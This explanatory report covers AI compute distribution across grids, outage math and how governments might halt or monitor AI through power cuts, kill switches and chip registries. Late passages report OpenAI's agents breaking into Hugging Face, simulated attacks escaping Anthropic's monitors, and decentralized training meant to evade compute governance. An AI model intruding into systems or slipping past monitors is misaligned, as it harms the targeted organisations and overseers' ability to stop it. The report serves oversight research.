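Networks of small contributors are short of compute, but large companies already own enough for several major runs and have spread it over many sites. The table adds up the sites that Epoch AI lists as operating by early June 2026.

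| Owner | Operating sites | Combined compute (H100-equivalents) | Largest site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13 | 1.7 million | 18% |
| Meta | 4 | 1.3 million | 58% |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1.3 million | 35% |
| Amazon | 3 | 1.1 million | 64% |

These totals leave out many smaller sites. Google's 13 sites stretch from Ohio to Oregon, with two in Texas and three in the West, so they draw on all three synchronous grids of the mainland United States. The smallest, at Red Oak in Texas, has about 47,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 140 times the combined total of the peers that contributed to an average Covenant-72B update.

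A tenth of the compute at Google's 13 sites could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about two months. Google uses these machines for cloud customers and its own products, so it would have to take the chips from that work. The fiber would cost little by comparison, judging by Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example.

Developers that rent their chips have less control over where the chips are. By early June, Epoch AI had named Anthropic as a user of operating sites in Indiana, Mississippi, Tennessee and New York, all on the eastern grid. Anthropic also rents chips from Google, which has sites on the other two grids.

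## What a single power cut would stop, and what it would leave running

Epoch AI has named Anthropic as a user of four operating sites. If a substation failed at one of them, the other three would keep working, but a collapse of the eastern grid could reach all four. The table shows how five ways of arranging machines would fare in power cuts of increasing size, assuming that the sites have no backup power and that the training software can keep running when machines drop out.

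| Arrangement | One site goes dark | One region goes dark | One synchronous grid goes dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | Training and use both stop | Both stop | Both stop |
| Linked campuses | Both continue at the other campuses, with less capacity | Both continue if some campuses are outside the region | Both stop for Wisconsin and Atlanta, but could continue at Google's 13 sites |
| Internet run on servers | Training loses one peer, or a few in the same building | Training loses several peers at once and may have to go back to a checkpoint | Training continues only if enough peers and the shared services are elsewhere |
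| Run on home cards | Training slows slightly, or stops if the site held every copy of one piece of the model | Training slows more, with a greater risk of losing a whole piece | Training continues only if every piece has a copy on another grid |
| Full copies of a finished model | That copy's users lose service | The copies elsewhere are unaffected | The copies on other grids are unaffected |

The rows for internet servers and home cards cover only training. Once a model trained in either way is finished, anyone who has downloaded it can run it, so the last row applies to its use.

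A site with a full copy of the model can keep running when another site fails, but it needs spare capacity to serve the failed site's users. In the earlier example, a company needed 31 racks to run 10,000 agents. With a 32nd rack, it could keep them all running if any one rack failed. To keep them all running after losing any one of the three mainland US grids, it would need 16 racks on each grid, or 48 in all.

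### Many sites on one grid

Epoch AI's 23 gas plants are a good test of whether spreading across many sites creates many failure domains. The appendix listing their coordinates does not name their synchronous grid. The plants are in nine states, from Wisconsin and Illinois in the west to New Jersey in the east and Georgia in the south. None is in Texas or near the Rocky Mountains, so all 23 appear to be on the Eastern Interconnection, like Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

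Some of the plants are also close together. LG&E Monroe and MPC Generating, both in Georgia, are about 300 meters apart and have 846 megawatts of spare capacity between them. Sayreville and Red Oak in New Jersey are about 1.1 kilometers apart and have 895 megawatts, more than the 779 at the largest single plant. If each pair shares a substation, one failure there could stop both plants, so the 23 sites make up at most 21 groups that can fail independently. Four more plants around Chicago, all within about 90 kilometers of one another, supply 16 percent of the total, and a regional blackout could stop all four.

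### Independent outages and shared ones

Suppose a training run uses N sites and needs at least K of them. If each site works a fraction a of the time and the sites fail independently, the chance that enough are working is:

chance = sum, for i from K to N, of C(N, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i sites out of N. Suppose a run needs at least six of eight sites, and each site works 99 percent of the time. All eight are up 92.27 percent of the time, exactly seven 7.46 percent and exactly six 0.26 percent. The run therefore has enough sites about 99.995 percent of the time and stops for 28 minutes a year on average. A run that needed all eight would stop for 28 days a year.

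A blackout that hits every site at once changes the result. The Iberian blackout lasted about 18 hours, and one such event every 20 years would average 54 minutes of outage a year. The table adds that risk to each grid and assumes a blackout takes down every site on that grid.

| Where the eight sites are | Average stop per year if the run needs six | If it needs four |
|---|---|---|
| No shared events | 28 minutes | under a second |
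| All on one grid | 82 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Four on each of two grids | 136 minutes | 4 minutes |

When all the sites share one grid, a once-in-20-years blackout causes most of the lost time, and adding more sites on that grid would not help. Splitting the sites between two grids helps only if the run can continue on four sites. If it needs six, the split makes things worse, because a blackout on either grid stops the run. A developer therefore has to choose the software and the locations together. Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, can continue with a single learner, while Pluralis's method learns more slowly when too many workers are missing.

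The 99 percent is an assumption, and a blackout of a whole US grid may be rarer than once in 20 years. The averages also apply only to accidents. Someone who cuts power on purpose can choose the sites, so the odds of a random failure are of little use for judging how well a run would withstand a deliberate cut.

### What the sites still share

Sites on different grids can still depend on the same service. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) identifies two kinds of central point: a single server through which the machines synchronize the model, and an organization that assigns work to the machines and monitors them. Earlier examples of shared services include the synchronizer in Decoupled DiLoCo, the programs that registered machines for INTELLECT-2 and the Cloudflare storage behind Covenant-72B. Any of these can fail while every site still has power.

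If one fiber link in Epoch AI's ring broke, the 23 sites would still form a chain. Each remaining link would carry one full gradient in each direction instead of 22/23 of one, so the run would barely slow down once the software had rerouted the traffic. A site that loses power also breaks the ring unless the signal can bypass it. If two non-neighboring sites lost power, the other 21 would split into two groups that could not exchange gradients, even though they still had electricity. A link across the ring would reduce this risk. At Epoch AI's prices, 1,000 kilometers of trench and fiber would cost about $60 million. The amplifiers along the route also need electricity.

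A faulty software update can stop every site that installs it, wherever the sites are. The data centers that disconnected together in Northern Virginia had a similar weakness in their protection systems.

The owner's decisions and accounts also affect every site. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July. The order affected users at every site at once without a power cut.

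### What remains on disk

A power cut does not delete the model, because its weights and checkpoints stay on disk. The operator can reload them when power returns. Even if the site never reopens, another site with a copy can take over.

Getting rid of the model would mean deleting every copy, which is impractical for an open-weight model that thousands of people may have downloaded. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all the derivatives they controlled, but not copies held by other people.

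An agent consists of a model and a program that lets the model use tools. According to Perez, the two usually run on servers owned by different companies, so a power cut at one company's site can leave the other part running. Messages the agent has already sent, orders it has placed and database changes it has made remain in place. The cut may also destroy the logs that investigators need to find out what happened.

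Gruetzemacher (2026) concludes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that if operators restore power without removing the cause of the problem, they return to the situation they had before the cut. A power cut can provide time, but somebody has to use it to find and remove the faulty system.

### Cutting the power on purpose

Elon Musk suggested in an interview with Tucker Carlson that governments might want a contingency plan for cutting power to AI data centers, according to a transcript in The Daily Wire. When Carlson asked what should trigger the plan, Musk had no precise answer but gave the example of losing control of a very advanced AI.

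*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out three conditions for switching off a system to work. People have to identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt those machines without causing a greater hazard. The second condition is easy to meet when a model runs on a single campus, but not when thousands of people run it on their own computers.

The third condition becomes harder to meet as the cut grows. Gruetzemacher divides emergency responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

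| Class | What it can include | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Measures at up to a single facility | Limited |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, and parts of the network | Substantial |
| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

He would reserve Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose control of their future. He also thinks an incident would rarely call for restricting just two or three data centers, because any incident too large for one site probably involves many systems or copies. If he is right, responders would have to go straight from a cheap local cut to a very expensive one.

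GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week would cause about $100 billion in economic damage, or about $1,000 per person.

A regional blackout would also cut power to homes immediately, while data centers with generators could keep running until their fuel ran out. Disconnecting only the data centers would be far more precise, but responders would have to reach each building and shut down its generators too, as the fire department did in the Emirates.

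Some governments have begun to authorize power cuts to data centers. GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025) reports that Texas passed a law in June 2025 that lets utilities disconnect large consumers such as data centers when demand is excessive. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and GCN does not describe any use of it to stop an AI system. It could still give utilities practice in disconnecting one large site without affecting its neighbors.

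*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, examines more extreme responses to an AI system spread around the world. They include a global internet shutdown, specialized AI tools, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the global internet particularly difficult.

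### One owner or none

A company's linked sites are harder to black out than a single campus, but no harder for the company itself to stop. Its engineers can halt a training run or withdraw a model from every site without cutting the power. Perez lists six points at which someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, those servers' chips and the power supply. Cutting the power is the bluntest option because it also stops everything else on the same machines.

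Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates machines in several places. In decentralized training, a community contributes the machines and nobody is in overall charge. Only decentralized training seriously threatens the ability to shut a system down, because outsiders have no owner to contact or compel.

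An AI system's owner may not stop it quickly, because they have to notice the problem first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI has since adopted. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in, but Axios' account includes no second incident of that kind to test this.

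Anthropic's results suggest some caution about relying on such monitors. Axios reports that half of 40 simulated attacks escaped the company's monitoring in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time.

An owner may also be unwilling to stop, and governments have few legal ways to force one to. Perez examined forty sets of AI rules in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop systems in only seven. None of the requirements in force covered the computing hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop running a model, cut off access to it and shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order these steps after certain incidents. Congress had not passed the bill by early October.

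Perez also had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of harm involving AI. By their classification, nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. In cases of economic, social or informational harm, the main thing missing was legal authority or an institution to act. In cases involving agents or physical harm, it was the technical means. Power cuts could help in some cases involving agents or physical harm, but more control over electricity would do little in the others.

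Volunteer networks have no single owner, but existing ones are less independent than their descriptions suggest. Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralized. The largest runs since then still relied on systems that one organization could shut off, such as Cloudflare's storage for Covenant-72B and Pluralis's own machines for Pluralis-8B. Pluralis could have ended its run without the contributors' agreement.

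Some developers want to remove these points. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that governments can control AI through computing power because large clusters are easy to detect and deny to others. It presents decentralized training as a way for networks of smaller participants to escape that control. Kryś and colleagues agree that spreading AI more widely could prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. The same feature that protects such a network from a dominant company would also protect it from a regulator.

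For now, the small size of these networks limits the risk. A network with no owner and no central service would be hard to switch off. A company with many sites could train a far more capable model, but it could be told to stop.

Finished models are a more immediate problem. Kryś and colleagues argue that running an open-weight model at scale still requires specialized chips, usually in central clusters that most people cannot afford, and that governments can intervene there. That argument is sound for services with millions of users but weaker for smaller ones. At Epoch AI's price of $3 million per rack, the 31 racks that could run 10,000 agents would cost about $93 million. Few individuals could pay that, but many companies could, and they could put each rack at a different site.

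### Finding the machines

To cut power to a machine, someone has to know where it is. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) begin their plans for a coordinated halt with location. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. Among other measures, they propose tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centers and moving AI computing into a small number of registered sites. They consider tracking and inspections technically ready. There are no working prototypes yet of chips that can securely report their own location.

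Concentrating computing at a few registered sites, as proposed, would make it easier to monitor and switch off than if it were scattered across hundreds, but a fire or grid failure would then take out a larger share of the service. A government that wants both reliable AI services and a dependable way to stop them could keep the sites apart and register all of them, though this would require more inspections.

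Researchers disagree about how much dispersal threatens such monitoring. In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call the fears overstated. They point out that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train leading models, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. The article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument because it requires less communication between machines.

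*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less confident than earlier work. It calls the assumption that leading models are trained in large, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile", and warns that governments could lose the ability to detect such training within a decade. It also cites a skeptic, Mueller, who considers AI compute ordinary distributed computing. He argues that governing it would require control over all such computing, which he thinks is unrealistic at best.

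Rahman (2026), also at MIRI, simulates a developer who spreads a training run over many small sites in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Each site is below the size at which a proposed international agreement would require registration. He concludes that such a developer could exceed every compute limit in existing or proposed rules.

This is less alarming for the largest runs because they are expensive and produce a weaker model than the same compute would in one cluster. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in a California law, the simulated hardware costs $3.8 billion, and the finished model is only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single well-planned cluster. Few organizations could spend that much, and those that could would have to buy thousands of chips without attracting attention.

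The simulation also extrapolates far beyond its evidence. Rahman based its main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. He acknowledges that the figures are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes that the developer has enough high-quality text for the largest runs, which would take more than anyone has gathered from the open web. His work supports the claim that the lower limits are vulnerable more strongly than the claim that anyone could secretly train a leading model.

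Rahman still considers monitoring possible. He recommends a registry of AI chips, limits on both the memory and computing power of unregistered machines, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections. Dispersed training is less efficient than training in one cluster, so it needs more chips, which makes it easier to detect through a registry. Heim and Pilz's argument about ownership also supports a registry, since tracking purchases works wherever the buyer puts the chips.

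A registry that included small sites would also show whom to contact or where to cut the power. The agreement that Rahman examines would register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. That would have covered a typical Covenant-72B peer, whose eight B200s equaled about 20 H100s, but not a Pluralis contributor with one gaming card, which equaled about a third of an H100. Barnett and colleagues hope that rules could exempt home computers unless advanced models had already spread widely or dangerous uses came to need very little computing power. They rate the technology for monitoring such computers among the least developed on their list.
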